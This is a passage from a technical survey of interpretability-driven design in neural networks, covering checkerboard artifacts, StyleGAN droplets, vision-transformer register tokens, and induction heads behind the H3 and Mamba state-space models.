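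### Checkerboards from uneven overlap

Sometimes the fault is visible in a network's output. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) examined images from several generators and found a fine checkerboard pattern, strongest in vivid colours. They traced it to transposed convolution, which many generators used to enlarge a grid of numbers.

In a transposed convolution, each input number multiplies the whole filter, and the layer adds the result to a window of the output. The window then moves by the stride for the next input. With a filter 3 wide and a stride of 2, three inputs A, B and C cover the output like this:

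| Output pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that reach it | A | A | A, B | B | B, C | C | C |
| Number of inputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Away from the edges, the count alternates between 2 and 1, because 3 is not a multiple of 2. In two dimensions, the counts for rows and columns multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions and others one:

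| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 3** | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Row 4** | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Row 5** | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The same uneven overlap affects the deconvnet pictures of 2013.

Training could in principle correct the imbalance. If the filter's weights are $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ and every input is 1, odd-numbered pixels away from the edges receive $w_1+w_3$ and even-numbered ones receive $w_2$. A flat area stays flat only if $w_2=w_1+w_3$, as with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Avoiding the pattern therefore restricts the filters a network can use, and in practice training rarely removes it completely.

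Choosing a filter size that is a multiple of the stride makes the overlap even, but doesn't guarantee a clean image. With a filter 4 wide and a stride of 2, every inner pixel receives two contributions. A flat area still becomes striped unless $w_1+w_3=w_2+w_4$, and the layer doesn't enforce this equality. Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap often learned filters that produced milder versions of the same pattern.

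They recommended splitting the layer into two steps. The first enlarges the grid by copying each number into a block of neighbouring pixels, and the second applies an ordinary convolution at stride 1. On a flat area, every inner pixel now receives the sum of all the filter's weights, so the area stays flat whatever the weights are.

They tested the new design on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real ones. When the last two layers used transposed convolution, the images contained patterns that repeated every 2 and every 4 pixels. Limiting transposed convolution to the last layer removed the 4-pixel pattern, and using the new design throughout removed both. The same patterns appeared in images from untrained generators with random weights, so adversarial training couldn't be the original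 cause. A designer can therefore check for the fault before training the network.

The discriminator is a second, weaker source of the pattern. Backpropagation through a strided convolution is itself a transposed convolution, so a discriminator that uses stride 2 passes uneven gradients to the generator. A discriminator with stride 2 in its first layer produced a strong 2-pixel pattern, while using stride 1 in that layer produced a very mild one.

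The evidence is pictures without quality scores, which show convincingly that the checkerboards went away but not that the images improved in other respects. The researchers also got better results when they enlarged the grid by copying values than by blending neighbouring ones (bilinear interpolation). They suspected that their other settings, tuned for the old design, might explain this. The diagnosis also relied more on arithmetic than on inspecting the network's internals, because the checkerboards were visible in the images and the overlap follows from the filter size and stride.

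### Droplets in StyleGAN

Most images from StyleGAN, Nvidia's generator of faces and other images, contained a blob resembling a water droplet. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) examined the generator's internal feature maps and found the droplet even where the finished image seemed clean. It appeared in every channel once the maps reached about 64 by 64 positions, and became stronger at higher resolutions. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have learned to spot such a regular flaw, and training should then have removed it.

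The researchers traced the droplets to adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), which StyleGAN used to control the look of an image. For each image and channel $x_i$, it subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a scale $s_i$ and a shift $b_i$ derived from the chosen style:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x_i)=s_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)}+b_i$$

Dividing each channel by its standard deviation erases how strong one channel was compared with another. Suppose a channel has 50 values of 1 and 50 of −1, so its standard deviation is 1. If every value were ten times as large, the standard deviation would be 10 and the normalised channel would be the same.

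A single extreme value gets round this. Adding one spike of 30 to those 100 values raises the standard deviation to about 3.1, which reduces the gap between the ordinary high and low values after normalisation from 2 to 0.64. With a spike of 60, the gap is 0.33. The generator can thus set the strength of the other values in the channel by adjusting the height of one spike. Karras and colleagues proposed that the droplet was such a spike.

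Two observations support this explanation. Removing the normalisation made the droplets disappear. The rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted, which suggests that the rest of the generator had come to depend on the spike.

Simply deleting the normalisation would have removed the droplets and slightly improved FID. But StyleGAN users can combine styles, for example by taking the coarse shape from one face and the fine detail from another, and this works only if something limits how much each style amplifies the channels. Karras and colleagues replaced the normalisation with demodulation, which adjusts the filter weights instead of the activations:

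$$\hat w_{ijk}=\frac{s_i}{n_j}\,w_{ijk},\qquad n_j=\sqrt{\epsilon+\sum_{a,b}s_a^2\,w_{ajb}^2}$$

Here $w_{ijk}$ is the original weight from input channel $i$ to output channel $j$ at position $k$ of the filter, and $\hat w_{ijk}$ is the adjusted weight. The sum covers every input channel $a$ and every position $b$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an output channel has two inputs, each with a single weight of 1, and the style scales them by 3 and 4. The square root of $3^2+4^2$ is 5, so the final weights are 0.6 and 0.8. If the inputs are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the output also has a standard deviation of 1. A spike in the activations no longer changes the scale, because the calculation doesn't use them.

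The droplets disappeared, but the scores changed much less than the pictures did:

| | Faces, before | Faces, after | Cars, before | Cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 4.40 | 4.39 | 3.27 | 3.04 |
| Precision | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.685 |
| Recall | 0.399 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.488 |

Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training images, and recall is the share of training images that the generator could produce. FID was practically unchanged for faces and improved by 7% for cars, while precision fell somewhat and recall rose. Karras and colleagues point out that all three measures rely on classifiers that respond more to texture than to shape. Such measures can fail to reflect a fault that is obvious to a viewer, so a search guided only by FID might never have selected this repair for faces.

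The complete redesign, StyleGAN2, reached an FID of 2.84 on faces, mostly because of other changes, some of which also began with inspection. Karras and colleagues noticed in videos that teeth stayed in place when a face turned, and blamed progressive growing, a method that adds higher-resolution layers during training. Replacing it and revising both networks lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.31. They then plotted how much each resolution contributed to the finished image and found that the highest did little more than sharpen it. Doubling the number of channels in the higher-resolution layers lowered FID to 2.84. The larger networks also improved the original StyleGAN, from 4.40 to 3.98, so simply trying a bigger model would have revealed part of that gain.

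Demodulation, the repair for droplets, introduced another fault. Its formula assumes that the inputs to each layer have a standard deviation of 1, but Song, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Proliferation*, measured these inputs in StyleGAN2 and found that their standard deviations are often far from 1. A few oversized channels can then dominate the next layer, spread through the network and damage the image. Setting one such channel to zero in an early layer fixed a faulty image, and inserting it into a good one caused similar damage. Song and colleagues saw no significant spread of this kind with AdaIN, which resets every channel's scale, so replacing AdaIN with demodulation had removed a protection against it.

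One remedy works on a trained generator. It finds channels whose average is more than two standard deviations from its usual value and shrinks them. The usual way to avoid bad StyleGAN images, the truncation trick, moves every style towards the average and so reduces variety. On faces, the new method gave an FID of 11.91, compared with 12.56 for truncation (lower is better). On cats, it gave 4.47, compared with 7.43 for truncation.

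Designers of other image models applied the warning about normalisation to group normalisation, which normalises channels in groups across the whole image. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) cites the droplets as a reason to remove every group normalisation layer from a diffusion model, and reports "no obvious downsides" once other changes had kept activations from drifting in size. In *LiteVAE*, Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2024) saw that some areas of their decoder's feature maps were far stronger than others. They replaced group normalisation with a form of demodulation in which the scales $s_i$ are learned directly instead of computed from a style, and report more balanced maps and better reconstructions.

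### From a visible fault to its cause

In all these repairs, researchers follow roughly the same procedure: they see the fault, measure it, find the operation responsible, change that operation and measure again. Finding the operation can be difficult because similar-looking faults can have different causes.

*VIVAT* (Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) catalogued five faults in autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a small grid of numbers and reconstruct it. Many image generators work within such a grid. One fault was a grid pattern in the reconstructions, similar to the one Odena and colleagues had traced to uneven overlap. Here it appeared when the adversarial loss, the part of the training signal that comes from a discriminator, had too much weight, and reducing that weight lessened the pattern.

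Another fault was a bright dot resembling StyleGAN's droplet. It first appeared in a corner, so the researchers suspected padding, the border of extra values that a convolutional layer adds around its input. Padding with mirrored pixels instead of zeros fixed a separate fault, a blurred frame around the image, but the dot began to appear all over the image. They then plotted activation norms through the decoder, the half that reconstructs the image, and saw the norms grow over several consecutive layers. They added a normalisation layer that takes position into account, and the dot disappeared. Karras and colleagues had removed their droplets by taking normalisation out, so copying the StyleGAN2 fix because the faults looked similar could have been a mistake.

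The final scores in *VIVAT* are less informative than the diagnosis. On ImageNet images of 256 by 256 pixels, the repaired autoencoder scored 31.25 on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of reconstruction accuracy, against 31.09 for the autoencoder of Flux, a leading image generator. At 512 by 512 pixels, it scored slightly lower than Flux's autoencoder, 33.82 against 33.99. Novitskiy and colleagues don't score each repair separately, and the models they compare differ in more than these faults. Their before-and-after pictures show that the dot went away, but the effect of removing it on the score is unknown.

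Researchers were still diagnosing such blobs in 2026. *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026) examines methods that use a diffusion model to restore damaged images, and traces their blobs partly to the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5, whose compressed images already contain regions of extreme values. The later Stable Diffusion XL has no such regions, so switching to it could reduce the fault. The paper's correction pulls extreme values back towards the normal range, which suppresses most blobs but doesn't always remove them completely.

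### Uses in 2025 and 2026

GRN remains in use as part of ConvNeXt V2, often in specialised image work. *BenthicDINO* (2026) trains a network on sonar images of the seabed and uses ConvNeXt V2 because of the 2023 diagnosis that masked training had produced dead channels in the original ConvNeXt. *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning for Domain-specific Gastrointestinal Disease Recognition* (2026) uses the base model, including GRN, to classify medical images.

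*CoAtNeXt* (2025), a stomach tissue classifier, keeps GRN and adds CBAM to the same block, whereas the 2023 ablation tested them as alternatives. Its designers argue that GRN compares whole channels and does little to pick out important regions of an image, which CBAM can do by weighting positions.

Channel attention has also spread beyond the model in which Ai and colleagues tested it. *CoD-Lite* (2026), which cites both squeeze-and-excite and *DiCo*, describes a real-time image compressor that replaces attention with convolution and channel attention. It also reports that most attention in its diffusion transformers was local. The convolutional version ran 14 times as fast at comparable quality, provided it learned from a transformer teacher.

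## Adding register tokens to vision transformers after reading attention maps

StyleGAN's droplets were spikes that the rest of the generator depended on. Vision transformers have a similar feature, a handful of tokens with extremely large values that can appear as bright spots in attention maps. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated what these tokens do and added new tokens, called registers, to take over their role.

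### From a failed object search to high-norm tokens

The work on register tokens began when LOST, a method that finds objects without labelled examples, performed poorly with DINOv2, the 2023 successor to the vision transformer DINO. LOST compares the vectors that a transformer computes for different image patches, picks a seed patch and expands from it to similar patches. DINO, a 2021 model that learned from images without labels, was a good basis for LOST because its attention maps are unusually clean, with the class token attending mostly to the main object. DINOv2 did well at other tasks, including depth estimation and segmentation (assigning every pixel to a class).

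Darcet and colleagues, who had all worked on DINOv2, found bright spots in plain areas of background in its attention maps. They saw the same spots in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and in OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The original DINO was the exception, with clean maps.

To find out what was unusual about the tokens at the bright spots, the researchers plotted the norm (length) of every token's final vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but a small, separate group was far higher. The researchers chose a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of tokens exceeded it, or about 6 of the 256 tokens in a 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches. The high norms emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

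A map of where these tokens occurred showed vertical stripes, which the researchers traced to a separate fault in the training code. The code shrank a 16 by 16 grid of position vectors to 7 by 7 without smoothing it first, so some positions received stronger updates than others. This was aliasing, which Zeiler and Fergus had also seen in AlexNet. Smoothing removed the stripes but not the high-norm tokens.

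### What the high-norm tokens contain

The researchers next compared each patch with its four neighbours at the input, before attention had mixed them. Patches whose tokens later reached a high norm were very similar to their neighbours, so the network could discard their content without losing much information.

They then trained linear probes on single tokens. To test for local information, one probe predicted a patch's position and another predicted its pixels. To test for global information, other probes predicted what the whole image showed.

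| Probe on one token | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position, correct | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft, correct | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet class, correct | 65.8% | 69.0% |

High-norm tokens held less local information and more global information than ordinary tokens. In aircraft classification, a single high-norm token came within about 8 points of the class token's 87.3% accuracy. On ImageNet, a high-norm token beat an ordinary one by only 3 points and fell far short of the class token's 86.0%.

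Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches with redundant content and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. They considered this harmless in itself, but the tokens lost the content of their own patches, which matters for tasks such as segmentation that need a good vector for every patch.

### Four extra tokens

If the model needs somewhere to store global information, register tokens can provide it. A register token is a learned vector added to the input sequence. It doesn't represent a patch, and it starts with the same values for every image. It takes part in attention in every layer, so it can exchange information with the other tokens. The model discards it after the last layer. Four registers lengthen a sequence of 257 tokens (256 patches and the class token) to 261 and add less than 2% to the computation.

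Darcet and colleagues trained three models with and without registers. In all three, the high norms disappeared from the patches. In DINOv2 they moved to the registers, and a register predicted the type of aircraft about as well as a high-norm patch had done (71.1% against 73.3%). The registers had evidently taken over the old role, but the effect on performance was uneven:

| | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Objects found |
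|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 38.9 | 0.511 | 11.7% |
| With registers | 84.7% | 39.1 | 0.512 | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 26.6 | 0.702 | 38.8% |
| With registers | 78.1% | 26.7 | 0.661 | 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 46.6 | 0.378 | 35.3% |
| With registers | 84.8% | 47.9 | 0.366 | 55.4% |

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. The last column gives the share of images in VOC 2007, a standard photo dataset, in which LOST located an object correctly.

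Registers improved DINOv2 by 20 points on object discovery, the task that had prompted the investigation, but the original DINO remained ahead at 61.9%. OpenCLIP did slightly worse with registers. It had little to gain because LOST used its value vectors, which were already free of the bright spots found in its keys and queries.

Some of the other gains may be unrelated to high-norm tokens. The researchers tested models with 0 to 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible spots and provide most of the benefit on segmentation and depth estimation, but ImageNet accuracy continued to improve as more were added.

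As Darcet and colleagues acknowledge, the Memory Transformer had already added extra tokens to improve machine translation in 2020, and other researchers had tried them in vision transformers during fine-tuning. Someone could have tested them in DINOv2 without looking at an attention map, but a search guided by ImageNet accuracy would probably have rejected them for DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, whose scores did not improve. The diagnosis gave researchers a reason to add the tokens before pre-training and indicated which tasks should benefit. This is a clearer case of visualisation guiding design than the 2013 redesign of AlexNet, which made several changes at once.

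### Moving the high norms without retraining

Retraining a large model just to add registers is expensive, and it leaves some doubt about what caused the gain, because two training runs can differ by chance. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* by finding out how the high norms arise.

After attention, each transformer layer passes every token separately through a small network, whose hidden units are called neurons. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the high norms appeared immediately after this network in layer 6. Fewer than 10 of its neurons were consistently very active at the affected tokens, and the same neurons were active at all of them. The researchers used this to build a "test-time register":

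1. Run a set of images through the model and mark the tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold.
2. For every neuron in the layers up to the point where high norms appear, average its activation at the marked tokens. Keep the neurons with the highest averages (ten for OpenCLIP).
3. Add one extra token, filled with zeros, to the input.
4. Whenever the model processes an image, copy each selected neuron's highest activation to the extra token and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

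The high norms then form in the extra token instead of in the image. By choosing other target tokens, the researchers could put them anywhere, even in the shape of a heart. The results for a large DINOv2 model were close to those of a version trained with registers:

| DINOv2 | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mIoU) | Depth error | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2% |
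| Trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2% |
| Test-time register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8% |

This is the best evidence that high-norm tokens caused the trouble with LOST. The first and last rows use the same trained weights, so neither extra training nor luck can explain the rise of more than 21 points. ImageNet accuracy did not change, which suggests the 0.4-point advantage of trained registers has another source, possibly just a different training run. Object discovery with OpenCLIP again barely changed, rising from 30.8% to 30.9%.

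Two further experiments support the 2023 account of what the tokens do. Setting the selected neurons to zero everywhere, without providing an extra token, reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the high norms somewhere. The researchers also placed high norms on the patches containing misleading words written across photographs. This reduced how often the words fooled CLIP, the OpenAI model that OpenCLIP imitates, from 50.5% to 7.5% of cases, which shows that a patch loses its local content when its token takes on a high norm.

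In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise between editing a trained model and fully retraining it. They keep a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and train a second copy, with registers added, to learn from it. The method needs no labels, and it improved segmentation and depth estimation.

Adding registers to a trained model does not guarantee that it will use them. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) displayed a robot controller's attention maps while looking for the causes of failures. The same few patches lit up in every frame from all three cameras, and the 12 brightest received 31.9% of all attention to the images. The learned position vectors caused this pattern. One had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22.

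Larchenko and colleagues added eight registers per camera and continued training, but the bright patches remained. They then copied those patches' position vectors into the registers and replaced each patch's own vector with the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this, the attention maps began to follow the objects and the robot's grippers. The researchers ran no ablation and say they have no evidence that the change raised the success rate, only that it made debugging easier. Unlike in DINOv2, the bright patches stayed in fixed positions whatever the image showed, so redundant content can't explain where they appeared.

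### Which parts of the diagnosis survive

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the 2023 experiments and extended them to other models. They found that bright spots in attention maps do not always correspond to high-norm tokens. The two coincide in the largest DINOv2 model, the focus of the original analysis, but in the next smaller one they tested, attention maps had bright spots where the norms were ordinary. Someone who sees a bright spot therefore has to plot the norms as well before concluding that the 2023 explanation applies.

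The link with model size is also weaker than it first seemed. Small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP had high-norm tokens, and the base-size OpenCLIP was affected at least as much as a far larger version. Size separated the affected models from the others only within the DINOv2 family. Darcet and colleagues had already seen bright spots in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models and suspected that the training method mattered, so these results refine the original finding more than they contradict it.

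To test what the tokens contain, Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model with the rest:

| Model | Position: ordinary | Position: highest norms | ImageNet class: ordinary | ImageNet class: highest norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
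| DINOv2, small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT, b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The finding about global information is well supported. In the first three models, classifying an image from a very high-norm token is 10 to 18 points more accurate than classifying it from an ordinary one. The difference almost disappears in small DINOv2 models, which have no real outliers, as expected from the original account. The loss of local information is less consistent. High-norm tokens were worse for reconstructing pixels in all of the first three models, but they clearly lost information about position only in DINOv2. In OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, even ordinary tokens contained little information about position.

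This account doesn't apply to Swin and PVT, which are hierarchical transformers that reduce the number of tokens in stages. PVT's high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for predicting the class, but their positions could be predicted perfectly from them, which could happen if they always formed in the same places. Neither model showed the strong link between high-norm tokens and redundant patches.

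Registers removed the bright spots from DINOv2, the only family for which the researchers had versions with and without them. ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points at every model size. The small model gained 0.5 points although it had no high-norm tokens to remove, which is another sign that extra tokens help classification in some other way. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the origin of the high norms an open question. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues identified explain how the high norms form, but not why training produces those neurons. Language models have similar tokens, called attention sinks, so the answer may not be specific to images.

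### Clean maps can still mislead

Part of the appeal of registers is that they make attention maps readable, and a designer might use those maps to choose the next change. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, show that this can be a mistake in large models. In a model with registers, attention updates the class token with

$$o=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_j v_j$$

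where $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ a value vector. An attention map laid over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. If the second sum dominates, the map can look clean and still say little about how the model reached its output.

The researchers removed each sum in turn from the last layer of DINOv2 and used CKA, the similarity score for layers, to compare the result with the full output. In the small and base models, the patches alone gave almost the same output. In the giant model, the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches alone did. For one example image, the patches' contribution was practically unrelated to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009.

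Lappe and Giese recommend leaving registers out of future models whose attention maps people want to interpret. But leaving them out isn't enough to make the maps reliable. In the giant DINOv2 without registers, the final class token depended mainly on its own state from the previous layer, so the last attention map was again a poor guide.

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are only a symptom. They found the patch whose final vector most resembled the class token and counted how often it lay inside the box around the labelled object. It did so in 42.7% of images for a vision transformer trained on labels, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet. Adding registers to the transformer removed the high norms, but the figure fell slightly, to 41.5%. With registers added to OpenCLIP, it fell from 39.8% to 37.6%. The original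 DINO has no high-norm tokens but scored only 45.3%.

They attribute this to "lazy aggregation". A label describes the whole image and most patches show background, so training lets information about the object spread into background tokens. Their remedy computes each entry of the image's summary vector by averaging only the patches whose values change least when a filter smooths their vectors. With this change, the label-trained model scored 55.1% and its high norms disappeared.

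In an OpenCLIP model, the new summary raised segmentation on VOC from 10.7 to 75.9 mIoU. Max pooling over all patches reached 71.9, so an existing operation gave most of the improvement, as with the channel-attention layers tried in ConvNeXt V2. However, max pooling lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.7 points, while the new method raised it slightly. The results mean that removing the high norms is not enough to make patch vectors describe their own part of the image. This is consistent with the 2023 results, because resemblance to the class token and high norms are different measurements.

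### Putting the registers' contents to use

Registers have spread to other large vision models. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes similar high-norm tokens in large-scale training on images and captions, and reports gains of 0.8% on a video benchmark and 0.3% on ImageNet after adding registers. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four registers by default. Most models still discard them at the output, but later experiments suggest doing so wastes information.

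In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct photographs from the output of DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Giving the decoder the four registers as well as the patches improved FID from 0.521 to 0.472 for DINOv2, and from 0.467 to 0.442 for DINOv3. They trained each decoder three times, and for each model, every run with registers scored better than every run without them. A decoder given only the registers recovered some colour and texture but few recognisable objects. Keeping the patches but swapping in another image's registers changed the brightness and blur of the reconstruction.

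This fits with a negative result from the reassessment, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a classifier the registers in addition to the class token and the average patch, and accuracy barely changed. The registers apparently repeat what the class token already holds for naming the object, but a decoder that otherwise receives only patches benefits from the information they add about overall appearance.

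*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) describes a different division, with object concepts in registers and background texture in high-norm patches. Its evidence is weaker. It comes from one layer of the small DINOv2, where the earlier studies found no genuine high-norm tokens, so the high-norm group is just the top 2.37% by norm. Removing the five most active features from the registers also disrupted the model's output about as much as removing the five least active (48% and 47%), which suggests the damage had little to do with which concepts were removed.

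The most ambitious use of registers so far is to pass information between images. *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that takes several pictures or video frames of a scene and calculates the depth of every pixel and the position of each camera. Its predecessor, VGGT, alternated between attention within each frame and global attention, in which every token attends to every token of every frame. Global attention used more computation than any other part of the model. When the researchers displayed its attention maps, they saw that most of the weights were close to zero, so they reasoned that a few tokens per frame might be enough to pass information between frames.

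The model has 16 registers per frame and replaces a quarter of the global attention layers with register attention, in which only the registers of different frames attend to one another. The next layer of attention within frames passes the result on to the patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a frame of 512 by 336 pixels has 672 patches, 16 registers and a camera token, so ten frames have 6,890 tokens. Global attention calculates 6,890², or about 47 million, weights per head, while register attention involves only the 160 registers and calculates 25,600.

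| | Global attention only | A quarter replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the position of 3D points | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Computation in the main network | 100% | about 77% |
| Memory in the main network during training | 100% | about 84% |

The change saves a lot of computation for a very small loss of accuracy. Replacing every global layer cut the time for 1,000 frames from 240 seconds to 12, but accuracy fell back to about the level of the original VGGT. The researchers identified the saving from the attention maps but had to find its limit by testing.

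The design also came only partly from inspecting the maps. It was obvious without them that global attention takes a lot of compute, and other groups had already reported the sparse maps and used them to speed up VGGT by merging tokens or skipping weights. The ablation compares register attention with full global attention, but not with those methods.

Wang and colleagues kept the registers at the output and fed them to a robot controller as extra input. The controller's average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, rose from 97.1% to 98.5%. They did not test patch tokens as the extra input instead, so the gain may come from the geometric information the reconstruction model encodes in general rather than from anything specific to registers.

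## Designing language model components from internal analysis

Language model designers often study one kind of network and use the findings to build another. Researchers have linked three components to such findings: the state updates of the H3 and Mamba models, gates on attention, and a lookup memory called Engram. The papers that introduced these components differ on whether the analysis came before the design.

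### How an induction head copies a pattern

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic discovered these heads by taking apart very small transformers. Given the text "green tea or green", a model with an induction head is likely to continue with "tea". It works as follows:

1. In an early layer, one head copies information about each token into the token after it. The vector for "tea" now also records that "green" came before it.
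2. In a later layer, the induction head processes the final "green". Its query matches the keys of tokens that came after an earlier "green", so it attends to "tea".
3. The head's output raises the score of "tea" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training. It needs two heads in different layers, so a one-layer model can't form it.

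Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just as in-context learning suddenly improved. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

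*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct test on larger models, in which the output of every induction head was set to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then fell to chance on an artificial sequence task, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so it presumably had another way of doing part of the task.

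### Recall tests and the design of H3

The cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model avoids this by reading the text in order and keeping a summary of fixed size, the state:

$$x_i = A\,x_{i-1} + B\,u_i,\qquad y_i = C\,x_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input at step $i$, $x_i$ is the state, $y_i$ is the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are learned matrices. The computation these models need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 they still predicted language less well than transformers.

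Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the reason with two artificial tasks. They chose the tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve them explains most in-context learning. In the induction head task, a model must recall the token that came after a special marker. In associative recall, it must recall the value paired with a key, so "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" should continue with 2. Two-layer models scored as follows:

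| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state-space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models were poor at remembering what follows a particular event and at comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed the H3 layer to do both. Like attention, it computes queries, keys and values, which it then combines as

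$$Q\odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The inner state-space model can delay each key by one step, and the outer one can keep a running total. In the associative recall example, the part of the layer that handles the key "a" could work like this:

1. At the token 2, the delayed key is "a", so the inner multiplication lets 2 into the running total.
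2. At 4, 3 and 1, the delayed keys are "c", "b" and "d". The product is zero, so nothing enters.
3. At the final "a", the query is active, and the outer multiplication lets the 2 out.

The delay does the same job as the first of the two heads in an induction circuit. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch an attention-based solution inspired by Olsson and colleagues and note that its first layer approximates the same shift.

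They then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not tested |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | – |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. But adding two ordinary attention layers to Gated State Spaces lowered perplexity by 4.2, more than replacing its layers with H3 did. When both models had attention, H3's perplexity was only 0.2 lower. An existing component could have provided most of the benefit, as with channel attention in ConvNeXt V2.

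H3 nevertheless meets the standard for inspection guiding design. The work on induction heads came first, the tests exposed a specific weakness, and the new layer directly addresses it. However, the inspected models were transformers, and Fu and colleagues diagnosed the state-space models from their test scores, without looking inside them. Associative recall was also an existing test, which they trace to a 2016 paper, so someone could have found the weakness without knowing about induction heads. The earlier analysis added a reason to think that fixing the weakness would improve language modelling.

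### How directly induction heads influenced Mamba

Orgad and colleagues give Mamba, a 2023 architecture that uses state-space layers and no attention, as an example of interpretability shaping future models. They write that induction heads directly influenced its "selective state updates". In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) do credit "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". Dao had also worked on H3.

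Earlier state-space models, including H3, apply the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every step, whatever the token. This makes it hard for them to ignore unimportant tokens. The selective copying task exposes the problem by asking a model to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among fillers. Mamba instead computes $B$, $C$ and a step size from the current token. In the simplest case, its update reduces to

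$$g_t=\sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)),\qquad h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t$$

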